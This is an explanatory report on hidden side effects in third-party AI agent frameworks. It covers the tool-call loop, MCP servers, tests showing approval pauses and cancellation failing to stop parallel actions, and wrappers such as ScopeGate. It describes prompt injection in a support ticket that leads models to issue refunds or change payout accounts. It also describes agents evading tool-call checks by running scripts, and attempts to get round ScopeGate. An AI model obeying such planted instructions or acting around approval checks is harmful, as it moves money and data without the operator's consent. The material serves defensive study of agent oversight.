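# Containing the hidden side effects of third-party AI agent frameworks

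## How agent frameworks act on the world

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly sending text to a language model, carrying out the actions that the model's reply calls for, and sending back the results. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers and search their own databases. Instead of building the whole program themselves, they can use an agent framework from another company or an open-source project. The framework is the software that runs this loop. It builds the model's input (the prompt), reads the output, runs the tools and returns their results. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does.

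Agents are useful because they have side effects. A side effect is any change or disclosure outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment, a saved file or a request to another computer. An operator who runs other people's code may face opaque side effects, which the operator cannot observe or cannot trace to a decision in time to stop them. Where these effects originate and where a check could catch them depend on which code performs each action and whose machine it runs on.

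### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money by itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary code has to read the output and act on it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, works on a developer's own computer. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README file.

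1. **Prompt.** The framework assembles a request with general instructions, a list of tools and a list of messages. Ahead of the user's sentence it inserts messages that the user did not type, among them a description of the agent's permissions and the name of the current folder. It sends all this to the model's servers.
2. **Model output.** The reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. Here the name is `shell` and the arguments give the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. At this point the call is still only text.
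3. **Parsing.** The framework recognises the item as a tool call and extracts the name and the arguments.
4. **Dispatch.** The framework finds the code that belongs to the name and runs it. For `shell`, that means starting a new process on the developer's computer.
5. **Side effect.** Printing a file changes nothing on the disk. A later call in the same turn that writes the diagram into the file does.
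6. **Result.** The framework adds the tool's output to the list of messages, under the same identifier as the call, and sends the longer list to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message for the user and no further tool call. One turn can include hundreds of calls. The model also generates the final message, such as "I added a diagram", so that message may not accurately describe the changes made to the disk at step 5.

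A reply may contain several tool calls, and a framework may run them in parallel. The code that runs them is a regular, deterministic program, as *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a programmer can add a check to it. An operator who writes the loop by hand controls steps 3 to 6 directly. Ready-made software handles those steps for the operator. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* recommends Tool Runner, a component that manages the calls automatically, and reserves the manual method for developers who need custom control.

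### Tools, and who writes them

What happens at step 4 depends on where the tool's code runs. Many tools run inside the operator's application or beside it on the same machine. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use is of this kind, where developers' own functions access their own systems. Other tools are hosted on someone else's servers. Anthropic hosts web search and code execution for its models and runs a separate loop for them. One request from the application can trigger several searches before a reply comes back listing what ran.

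Tools from outside authors often reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though downloads are a loose measure of use.

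In the Model Context Protocol, the application containing the agent is the host, and it creates one client to exchange messages with each server. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the protocol's specification, illustrates the two main kinds of message with a weather service. The client first sends `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each tool. The definition of `get_weather` contains its name, a description in plain language, and a schema requiring a location. The framework puts these definitions into the prompt. When the model's output names `get_weather` and gives "New York" as the location, the client sends `tools/call` with that name and argument, and the server returns a line of text with the temperature. To handle the call, the server runs whatever code its author wrote, and the client receives the result but not the code.

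A remote MCP server runs on its provider's infrastructure and takes requests over the web (Google Cloud, *MCP server overview*), while a local one runs on the operator's machine. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentBound* that, in practice, the agent starts many local servers as child processes, which inherit its operating-system privileges. If the agent's account can read the customer database, so can a small tool downloaded to format dates. MCP does not prevent this, because it defines only messages and roles and leaves the host to enforce policy.

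A shell tool is a special case because it accepts any command that the operating system understands, whereas a refund tool does one thing. The program that the command starts can open files, contact other computers and launch further programs without any new tool call. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post on how tools describe their own behaviour, warned that a single planted instruction could make an agent with unrestrained shell access leak data, whether the shell tool came through MCP or with the host. The post also observed that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and that the risk is a property of the combination.

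Some frameworks also start sub-agents. A sub-agent is another run of the same loop, with its own prompt and tools, that handles part of the task and returns a result to the main loop. Its tool calls have side effects like any others. If the framework runs the sub-agent in parallel, those calls happen while the main loop does other work or waits.

The parts of one agent can therefore come from four kinds of author:

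| Part | Who writes it | Where it usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Model provider | Provider's servers |
| Provider-hosted tools, such as web search | Model provider | Provider's servers |
| The loop, prompt assembly, built-in tools such as the shell | Framework author | Operator's machines |
| Local MCP server | Tool author | Operator's machines |
| Remote MCP server | Tool author | Tool author's servers |
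| Settings, credentials, choice of tools, tools for in-house systems | Operator | Operator's machines |

One company may supply several parts of an agent system. In Codex, OpenAI supplies the model, the framework and a hosted search tool, and the user can add MCP servers from other sources. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

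### Older ideas from computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program use one's data while making sure that it cannot release them. The tutorial pictures protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door who checks every request. For agents, the guard corresponds to the enforcement point, where software holds an action, checks it against a policy, and allows or refuses it. For example, a function that compares each refund with a €100 limit before it contacts the payment service is an enforcement point.

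Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for such systems, and three of them bear directly on agents.

*Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, this means that every side effect must pass through an enforcement point and have no other path. A shop lacks complete mediation if it checks all refunds made through its refund tool but a script on the same machine can reach the payment service directly. The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it depends on a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request.

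*Least privilege* means that each program has only the permissions its job needs. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries should have a key for reading orders but not one for issuing refunds. The rule mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes unintended uses of a permission less likely, because fewer privileged programs interact. If someone does misuse a permission, there are fewer programs to inspect.

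Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses any action that has not been explicitly permitted. For example, an email tool with a list of approved recipients refuses to send to an address that nobody has considered. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this rule because its mistakes are easier to notice. If someone forgets to approve a legitimate recipient, the tool refuses a proper email and a colleague soon complains, whereas if the tool relies on a list of prohibited recipients and someone leaves a dangerous one off, the email goes out and perhaps nobody notices.

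They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves a second look but may turn out to be acceptable.

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story that Hardy called "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

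The user had no right to touch that file, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy located the fault in the compiler's authority, which came from two sources, the company and the user, with no means of stating which of the two it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with a capability from the company and its debugging output with one from the user, who could not hand over a permission that he did not have. (Writers on agents also use "capability" more loosely, for any resource that a tool may reach.)

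An agent framework is in the same position as the compiler in the confused deputy problem. It holds the operator's credentials and acts on text from customers, web pages and other tools. If a ticket contains the sentence "refund order 1182 to the account below" and the model follows it, the payment service receives a request with the shop's valid key, even though a stranger wrote the instruction. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection. The framework can also take a wrong action without an attacker, for example if the model puts the wrong account number into a call.

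### One support ticket, five side effects

Suppose a shop runs a customer-support agent on a third-party framework. The shop wrote the agent's instructions and a refund tool that contacts its payment service. The framework came with a shell tool and an email tool. The shop also added two tools by other authors. The file-writing tool runs as a local MCP server, and the translation tool runs on its author's servers. A Portuguese customer writes that her kettle arrived broken, attaches a photograph and asks for her money back. The shop requires an employee to approve each refund.

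Handling this ticket produces five side effects. The model's output specifies only two of them, the refund and the email. The other three come from code that runs during other calls. The letters labeling the effects do not indicate the order in which they occur.

To issue a refund, the model outputs a call to the refund tool with the customer's account and an amount of €45. The framework holds the call until an employee approves it. The tool then contacts the payment service, which transfers the money.

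**(b) The usage report.** The model's output calls the file-writing tool to save a note about the case. The tool saves the note on the shop's machine and also sends its developer a report containing the tool's name and the note's length. The tool's description does not mention this report. The tool is based on an example by Adam and colleagues, in which a file-writing function quietly collects the same two facts.

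**(c) The program's network request.** The model's output calls the shell tool with a command to shrink the photograph, and the framework starts the image program it names. Before opening the picture, the program contacts an internet server to check for updates. The tool call contained no network address.

**(d) The email.** The framework handles the refund in one branch while a sub-agent handles the correspondence in a parallel branch. The refund branch pauses until the employee answers its request. The sub-agent keeps running, and its model output triggers a call to the email tool. The customer is told that her €45 is on its way before the employee has answered.

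**(e) The onward transfer.** To get an English translation, the framework sends the ticket's full text, including the customer's name and address, to the hosted translation tool. The tool author's server passes the text to another company for translation and returns the English version to the shop. No program on the shop's machines takes part in the transfer to that company.

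## Why the operator cannot see or stop every action

In the kettle example, the shop's employee controls only the refund. The other four side effects happen without approval because of hidden tool code, a program started from the shell, a vendor's server, and the order in which the framework runs its branches.

### Tool code that does more than its description

When the file-writing tool saves its note, the shop's log shows a file name, the text and a success message. The log would look the same if the tool sent no usage report. An employee who had to approve the call would see only the note. The shop could discover the report by reading the tool's source code or watching the machine's network traffic, but traffic records may reveal it only after the data has left. (Tool descriptions can also be false or out of date.)

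Third-party code can display an approval step and then ignore the answer. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested public workflows for n8n, a program for automating office tasks. They ran each of 59 workflows twice from the same starting point, once with Approve and once with Reject. Four carried out the protected action after Reject. Three of these never checked the approval value, and one of the three sent a reply to a customer. The fourth entered its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" into the status field there. A check of the source found an approval step in all four, so an operator who looked at the workflow diagram would have seen one. The researchers had picked workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not a rate for n8n workflows in general.

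### Actions that never become a tool call

The image program's update check is harder to trace because the shop's log shows only the shell command. A network monitor might record a connection to an unfamiliar server, but not the ticket or line of model output that led to it.

An agent can also act through a program it writes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a project that requires running the tests before each commit (a change recorded in the project's history). A check on tool calls can look for the command `git commit`. But if the agent writes a script containing that command and later runs the script by name, the tool calls show only a file being saved and then run. To catch the commit, the check would have to analyze the script or monitor the operating system while the script runs. The same applies to a compiled program or any process that a tool starts.

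Many of the rules operators write for agents concern commands, file access and connections. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. A language-model pipeline classified 29% as rules about a single command, file access or connection, and another 16% as rules about the order of several such events or the flow of data between them. People checked a sample of 100 statements.

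Some frameworks do not apply their standard checks to the shell tool. *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the OpenAI Agents SDK, describes functions that developers can attach to a tool to inspect each call before and after it runs. These functions do not cover the framework's built-in shell, computer-control and file-patching tools, or the tools that OpenAI hosts. A newer version of the page adds that they also do not cover handoffs, in which one agent passes a task to another.

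### Tools and agents on a vendor's servers

The shop cannot see or block the onward transfer of the ticket, because the transfer starts on a computer the shop does not run. The shop's only technical control is deciding how much of the ticket, if any, to send to the translation tool.

When a vendor runs the whole agent, the operator may not see the individual tool calls either. Forrester's *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* notes that a company using such an agent controls neither its code nor its prompts, and receives a limit on what the agent can access and some claims about its behavior. The article is an analyst's opinion and contains no measurements, but it gives the example of an agent with permission to read individual customer records. The agent retrieves 200 of them in separate queries and compiles them into a database that nobody had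 permission to export. If the compiling happens on the vendor's servers, the company's own systems record 200 ordinary lookups.

### The framework's own control flow

The early email goes out because the email tool runs while the refund is still waiting for approval. No hidden code or remote machine is involved. The tool does what its description says, in response to a tool call that the shop can log.

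Operators have reason to expect that pausing an agent for human review stops all of its actions. OpenAI writes that human review "pauses the run so a person or policy can approve or reject" an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the same feature in LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework, pauses execution of the graph, the whole network of steps that makes up the agent. A user on the forum of LangChain, which makes LangGraph, likewise told MSJavaScript in the thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* that the pause applies to a run. An older LangChain guide made the narrower claim that if a person rejects an action, the developer can prevent the graph from executing that step.

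Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether frameworks deliver what such wording suggests. He formulated the expectation as four clauses, which he calls the barrier contract:

- **B1, approval.** No gated effect of the run executes between the pause and the decision. (A gated effect is one that the operator wants held for approval.)
- **B2, rejection.** A rejected effect never executes.
- **B3, resumption.** Each effect executes at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the run.
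- **B4, cancellation and timeout.** Once the calling program has learned that the run has stopped, no further effect of the run takes place.

An effect counts as executed when the tool can no longer undo it by itself, for instance after handing an email over for delivery. No framework formally specifies these clauses. Khan inferred them from feature names, the documentation, and an issue in which a LangGraph maintainer recorded the missing barrier as a defect. He therefore calls a violation a "contract mismatch" and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

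*Stop Means Stop* is a July 2026 preprint by Khan, an independent researcher working alone. It also presents SoundGate, his own gate outside the framework, so the same person made the measurements and proposed the remedy. He tested six open-source frameworks. He did not test closed platforms hosted by vendors, because they offer no local program to instrument, so the results are not evidence for or against them.

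The main tests used no language model. Pausing and cancelling are functions of the framework, and a model would only have added randomness. For each feature, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal a fault, with ordinary functions as its steps. Each side effect was a line added to a log, which showed when it happened and how many times. He decided before each test what would count as a violation:

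- **Approval.** One branch asks for approval while another branch in the same step has a side effect. It is a violation if the effect happens during the pause. Khan then rejected the request to see whether the rejection came too late.
- **Resumption.** A step has a side effect, asks for approval and receives it. It is a violation if the effect happens twice.
- **Cancellation.** The caller cancels a run while a tool is working. It is a violation if the effect happens after the caller has received notice of the cancellation.
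- **Timeout.** A deadline passes while a tool is working. It is a violation if the effect happens after the caller has received notice of the timeout.

"Yes" in the table means that Khan observed the violation.

| Framework and version | Effect during approval pause | Effect repeated on resumption | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous code | Yes |
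| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous code | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no for asynchronous code | No, and it refuses timeouts on synchronous tools |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before the action | Not tested | Yes on a worker thread | Effect happens, and the caller hears of the timeout only afterwards |
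| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, even for asynchronous code | Yes |

All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action failed the approval test because the rejection came too late. LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five represent four independent designs. The human-input feature that Khan examined in CrewAI asks for feedback after the tool has run, so it has no pause before the action to test. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

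### The sibling leak in the early email

Khan calls the approval failure a sibling leak, because the effect comes from a branch running alongside the one that asks for approval. In LangGraph, the branches that start together form a superstep, and the framework moves on only when each of them has finished or paused. If the shop's agent ran on LangGraph, the early email would come about like this:

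1. The framework starts the refund branch and the correspondence branch in the same superstep.
2. The refund branch reaches its approval request, and the framework suspends that branch.
3. The correspondence branch keeps running and calls the email tool. The customer reads that her €45 is on its way.
4. The superstep ends. Only now does the framework return control to the shop's application, which shows the request to the employee.
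5. The employee rejects the refund, perhaps because the photograph shows a different kettle. No money moves, but the email has already gone.

The employee cannot prevent this by answering faster, because the approval request appears only after the email has left. Khan confirmed this sequence with a tool that sent a real web request to a local server. The web request arrived 512 milliseconds before his script delivered the rejection. Varying the pause from zero to two seconds made no difference.

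He also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request at a random position. All 577 effects in the same superstep as the request happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in a later superstep happened during the pause, nor did any of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path. The shop could therefore prevent the early email by placing the correspondence step after the approval. This works if the shop lays out the steps itself, but in some frameworks the model's reply determines which calls run together.

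In another LangChain forum thread, *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user named Pawel explained the technical reason for the leak in a reply to gui. When one branch fails with an ordinary error, LangGraph cancels the other branches still running. The code explicitly exempts approval pauses, because the run should be able to continue after a pause.

Khan's test puts the approval on one branch and the side effect on another, so a framework author could object, with some justification, that the shop attached its approval to the refund and the refund did wait. Deng and colleagues gave each action its own approval, using a different CrewAI feature, Flows, in version 1.15.37, and no rejected action ran in any of 672 trials. The leak thus depends on the approval pausing one action rather than the whole run. But operators who read that the run pauses will expect the email to wait too.

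### Repeated, cancelled and late work

LangGraph resumes an interrupted step by running it again from its first line. Suppose the shop's refund step records a credit note in the accounts and then pauses for an employee's approval. When the employee approves, the step starts over and records a second credit note. LangGraph documents this behavior. LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid repeating work by keeping a record of what has been completed.

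Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool's author wrote the code. Python can stop an asynchronous function while it is waiting for something, but it cannot stop a function that is blocking a worker thread. That function finishes its work even after the operator has seen the run cancelled. In Node, where LangGraph.js runs, even asynchronous functions continue after cancellation. An operator who swaps one email tool for another could therefore end up with one that can't be cancelled, even though the framework's settings haven't changed.

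The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's general deadline function, and the tools still finished after the deadline expired. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the effect had happened. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not let developers set a timeout on a synchronous tool, so they cannot set one that the framework would be unable to enforce.

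Other controls have similar timing problems. OpenAI warns that checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default, so the agent may already have used tools by the time a check fails. Developers can instead require the check to finish first. Deng and colleagues found that another framework, Agno 3.1.12, could act on approval that the user had withdrawn. In four banking trials, the user approved a transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. Agno carried out the first transfer before it processed the new message.

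### How often models trigger the leak

The tests without a model show what the frameworks allow. When a model decides the next actions, a sibling leak also requires the model to request several calls in one reply. Khan measured how often this happens with ten tasks of his own. Each task offered one consequential tool, such as a refund or a transfer, and two lookup tools that only read data. He gave each model each task 100 times, without the consequential call ever running, and counted the replies that combined that call with at least one lookup.

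He then ran live models on LangGraph, 300 times each, on the three tasks that had produced most of these replies. An effect happened during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Replies with the triggering plan, ten tasks | Leaks in live runs, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (V4 Flash for the plans, deepseek-chat for the live runs) | 0% | 0 of 300 |
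| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |

The percentages cover runs in which the model called the consequential tool, and they depend on the service that connects to the model. Through one shared service, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models almost never combined calls, even after Khan removed the consequential tool and with it any reason for caution. He therefore measured these three again through other providers, and the table gives the new figures. Llama 3.3 rose from almost zero to 8%, and to 90% on one clean-up task.

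In the live runs, every reply that contained the triggering plan led to a leak, and no other reply did, so the leak rate equaled the rate at which the models produced the plan. The same was true for GPT-4o on LlamaIndex Workflows (121 leaks in 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 in 300).

These figures do not estimate how often a deployed agent would pay an unauthorized refund, and Khan does not claim that they do. In the live workflow, Khan put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other. The models' replies had combined that action with harmless lookups, so if an operator attached the approval to the refund tool itself, only the lookups would run during the pause. GPT-4o, the model with the most leaks, also dates from 2024.

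The triggering plan did not appear on tasks that Khan had not written. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, and recorded 431 turns with tool calls. About one turn in seven contained parallel calls, but these were mostly lookups. None of the 71 batches with a consequential call also contained a lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then made their changes one after another. Khan concludes that the gap is "latent" in everyday use.

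The exceptions were batches with several consequential calls, which resemble the refund and the email more closely than the lookups do. Nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches with a consequential call contained more than one, and none of Claude's did. Khan chose five tasks that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, and GPT-4o requested both in one reply in all 500 runs. Because he selected the tasks this way, the result is weak evidence about an average workload, but such tasks are common in the benchmark. The reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes.

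An attacker can also get a model to produce this plan. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a support ticket and ran each of four models on it 100 times. GPT-4o combined the refund with lookups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases, the refund happened during the pause. The workflow again had the approval on a separate branch, so the same caution applies.

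### Reports from users

Khan searched the public issue trackers of all six frameworks for similar failures and counted 13 direct incidents reported by other people in the trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work after a pause, five concern parallel approval requests, and two concern cancelled work that continued. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user cancelled it, which matches Khan's own test result.

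The evidence for the sibling leak is weaker. The five reports on parallel approvals describe the framework mishandling several pending requests at once, but none describes an action taking place while somebody was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may never learn that an effect came before their rejection, or may blame the tool, but the reports cannot confirm this. They also don't show how often the problem occurs, because nobody knows how many runs there were. Most of them come from the project with the largest tracker.

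### Can framework authors close the gaps?

A control that relies on the framework's control flow is only as reliable as that control flow. An approval pause or a cancel button, for example, stops only the work that the framework actually holds back. A check inside the tool runs immediately before the action, whichever branch called it, but it can still let repeated work through. If LangGraph runs a €45 refund twice, each payment is below a €100 limit, so the check passes both unless it keeps its own record of earlier refunds.

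Khan concludes that the decision to release an effect should come from outside the framework. However, there is good evidence that framework developers can repair their own software. Three of the frameworks already avoid repeated work after a pause. LangGraph has code for cancelling parallel branches, but would need a rule for holding them back. Deng and colleagues repaired a scheduling fault in CrewAI 1.15.37. After some pauses, the framework recorded an approval but never ran the approved step, leaving 336 of 672 approved actions undone. When they patched a copy of the framework's source code, all 672 ran.

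Khan accepts that a repair inside the framework is possible. He gives three options for a framework that runs branches in parallel and suspends only the one awaiting approval. It can make the other branches wait, which is slower. It can let them run, which produces the leak. Or it can send every effect through a separate component, which could be part of the framework, that holds the effect until the approval decision arrives.

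However, building approval into the framework does not settle which actions should wait for it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools saves the exact call, suspends it and continues from the same point after approval. This would keep the refund from being changed or repeated. But the design also deliberately lets the agent continue with other tasks while the call is suspended, which could include sending the email.

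Switching to a different kind of engine also solves only part of the problem. Khan tested Temporal, which records each completed action so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal did not repeat work after a pause, but it still ran a parallel action while the workflow waited for approval. Its documentation does not suggest that the parallel action would wait.

An outside control also has a practical advantage, because an operator who relies on framework authors for repairs needs them in every framework it runs and has to retest them after each update. LangGraph's developers have merged a partial fix for single approval requests, but the issue about the general barrier was still open in July 2026. A complete repair would be worth having because it would protect operators who never install anything else. It would hold the email until the employee had answered, but it would not affect the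 usage report, the image program's update check or the copy of the ticket at the second translation company.

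## Wrappers around tool calls

An operator can add a wrapper without waiting for framework developers to change their software. A wrapper is code inside the application that checks a tool call after the framework has extracted the tool's name and arguments from the model's output, and before any of the tool's own code runs.

### How a wrapper reaches a verdict

A wrapper receives the tool's name, the arguments and context about the session, such as which customer is logged in and which calls the agent has already made. It checks them against a policy and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask. If the verdict is deny, the tool does not run and the model receives a message about the refusal. If the verdict is ask, a person decides whether the tool runs.

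Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, write this decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

The Agentao framework first refuses anything on a built-in list of unsafe operations. In read-only mode, it also refuses every tool that can change something. It then applies the restrictions for the current run, the operator's rules and the rules of the chosen mode, in that order. If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person to confirm the call if the tool is flagged as requiring confirmation, and otherwise runs the tool. A known tool can therefore run without confirmation if nobody wrote a rule for it or set its flag.

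The model's output must not be able to change the policy, so the policy can't be kept in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The model may follow those instructions, but nothing enforces them. As Microsoft points out, they reach the model in the same stream of text as users' messages and retrieved documents, some of which an attacker may have written.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

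Frameworks already restrict agents by letting the operator choose which tools the model can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this capability gating. Per-call authorization decides whether a tool may be called with particular values. The shop in the kettle example exposes its refund tool so that the agent can issue refunds, but exposing the tool doesn't determine whether the agent may send €45 to this account for this customer.

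Checking a tool call against a schema does not show that the call is authorized. A schema for a payment can require the account to be text and the amount to be a number, but an attacker's account number is also text. If a framework runs every call that has a known name and well-formed arguments, it treats the model's output as both the request and the permission for it. The framework is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own authority, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

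In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, published an audit of three products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents use the payment company Stripe. He read the public source code of an exact version of each, so that others can inspect the same code. He examined whether the software, by default, checks the actual argument values after the model emits a call and before the side effect happens. The check had to be deterministic and had to refuse the call if anything went wrong.

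None of the three had such a check:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool's name, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run the tool. An operator can add a component that asks a person for approval, but it is not there by default.
- **LlamaIndex** confirms that the name exists and passes the model's arguments to the tool. If the name does not exist, the model gets a "tool not found" result, and the framework records no security event.
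- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit** lets the operator list the permitted actions and use a Stripe key with limited powers. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and redirect address from the model's output. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

He presents these as design choices that leave the job to the operator, and reports no vulnerability. That seems fair, since a framework developer cannot know which accounts a shop has verified. A framework could still refuse to run a payment tool until the operator supplies a policy. The audit does not show how many operators add their own checks.

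The missing check matters more the more often models request calls they should not. In a separate benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that made a forbidden action look like part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials, and 15 flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 100% for GPT-4o mini to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The trials ran in a sandbox where no real payment could happen, and he wrote all the scenarios himself.

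### ScopeGate, step by step

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a wrapper, ScopeGate, to fill the gap. It uses no language model and returns only allow or deny. Suppose the shop installs it with a policy for the refund tool. The policy accepts only the account from which the customer paid, sets a ceiling of €100, and requires an idempotency key, an identifier by which a payment service can recognize a repeated request. The €45 refund, effect (a), then goes through these steps:

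1. **Scope.** ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. The refund tool is there, so the check continues. A misspelled name or a tool that the agent discovered during the run would fail here.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value on its allow-list. The call names the customer's account, which is the only one on the list for this ticket.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number from zero up to the ceiling. Since 0 ≤ 45 ≤ 100, the call passes.
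4. **Idempotency.** The trusted session context must contain a key. The shop's application has created one from the ticket number, so the model did not have to supply it.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every step, and it treats any error along the way as a denial. The refund has passed, so ScopeGate allows it.

If a planted instruction replaced the customer's account with a stranger's, the call would fail at authorization. A refund of €4,500 would fail at the money ceiling. But a refund of €95 to the right customer for a €45 kettle would pass every step, because the policy contains no rule that compares the amount with the order. ScopeGate also cannot check whether the kettle is broken. The shop would still need its employee's approval, and would have to arrange it separately because ScopeGate has no "ask" verdict.

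ScopeGate also only partly handles repeated work. In its published algorithm, the idempotency step checks only that a key is present. If LangGraph runs the refund step twice, ScopeGate allows both calls, and the payment service has to detect that they carry the same key.

The allow-list is harder to get right than the algorithm. Mellafe Zuvic requires that the policy stay fixed during a conversation and that no part of it come from model output, directly or indirectly, including anything a model drafted offline before deployment. The shop would therefore have to use the customer's login to look up the account in its payment records. If it copied the account number from the ticket, whoever wrote the ticket could choose where the money went.

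### Tests of ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with payment tools and a simulated merchant to demonstrate a wrapper called ScopeGate. He fixed the model's output to a call that would change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch made the change. When the same call went through ScopeGate, it failed authorization and the tool never ran.

He then looked for ways around the check. He tried 48 forbidden calls that contained invisible characters, look-alike letters, altered tool names, values of the wrong type, odd amounts or missing keys, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. In an adaptive test, the language model GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate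 allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls from two other models.

The set of forbidden calls exposed an error in an early prototype, which accepted NaN as an amount. NaN ("not a number") is a special value in computer arithmetic, and any greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A rule that refuses amounts greater than €100 therefore accepts NaN. The corrected rule accepts only finite numbers within the range, so it refuses NaN.

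The results are encouraging, but they come from small tests by the tool's own author. Even if the ten harmless calls were a fair sample of a shop's work, zero refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of about one in four. The attack results are also less surprising than they look, because the allow-list in the payout tests held a single account, and code that compares a value with a one-item list is easy to get right. Nobody tested whether a shop with thousands of customers could keep its lists accurate without refusing proper refunds. Mellafe Zuvic says the zeros apply only to these attacks and this budget, and leaves longer attacks and testing by outsiders to future work.

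### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

A company that uses several frameworks has to write each rule again for each one, and its security team has no single place to review them. On June 2, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format for policies together with software that evaluates them. It belongs to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. (A different project, the Agent Control Standard, launched six days earlier with the same abbreviation, according to Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*.)

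ACS defines eight interception points where the application, called the host, can request a verdict. The last column of the table gives rules the shop could write.

| Interception point | When the host requests a verdict | Possible rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Do not start without a refund limit in the settings |
| `input` | When the user's message is ready | Flag a ticket that contains orders to the agent |
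| `pre_model_call` | Before the prompt goes to the model | Remove card numbers |
| `post_model_call` | After the model replies | Refuse a reply that requests two refunds |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Refuse refunds above €100 |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns its result | Remove other customers' addresses |
| `output` | Before the final answer goes out | Block a promise of a refund that nobody has approved |
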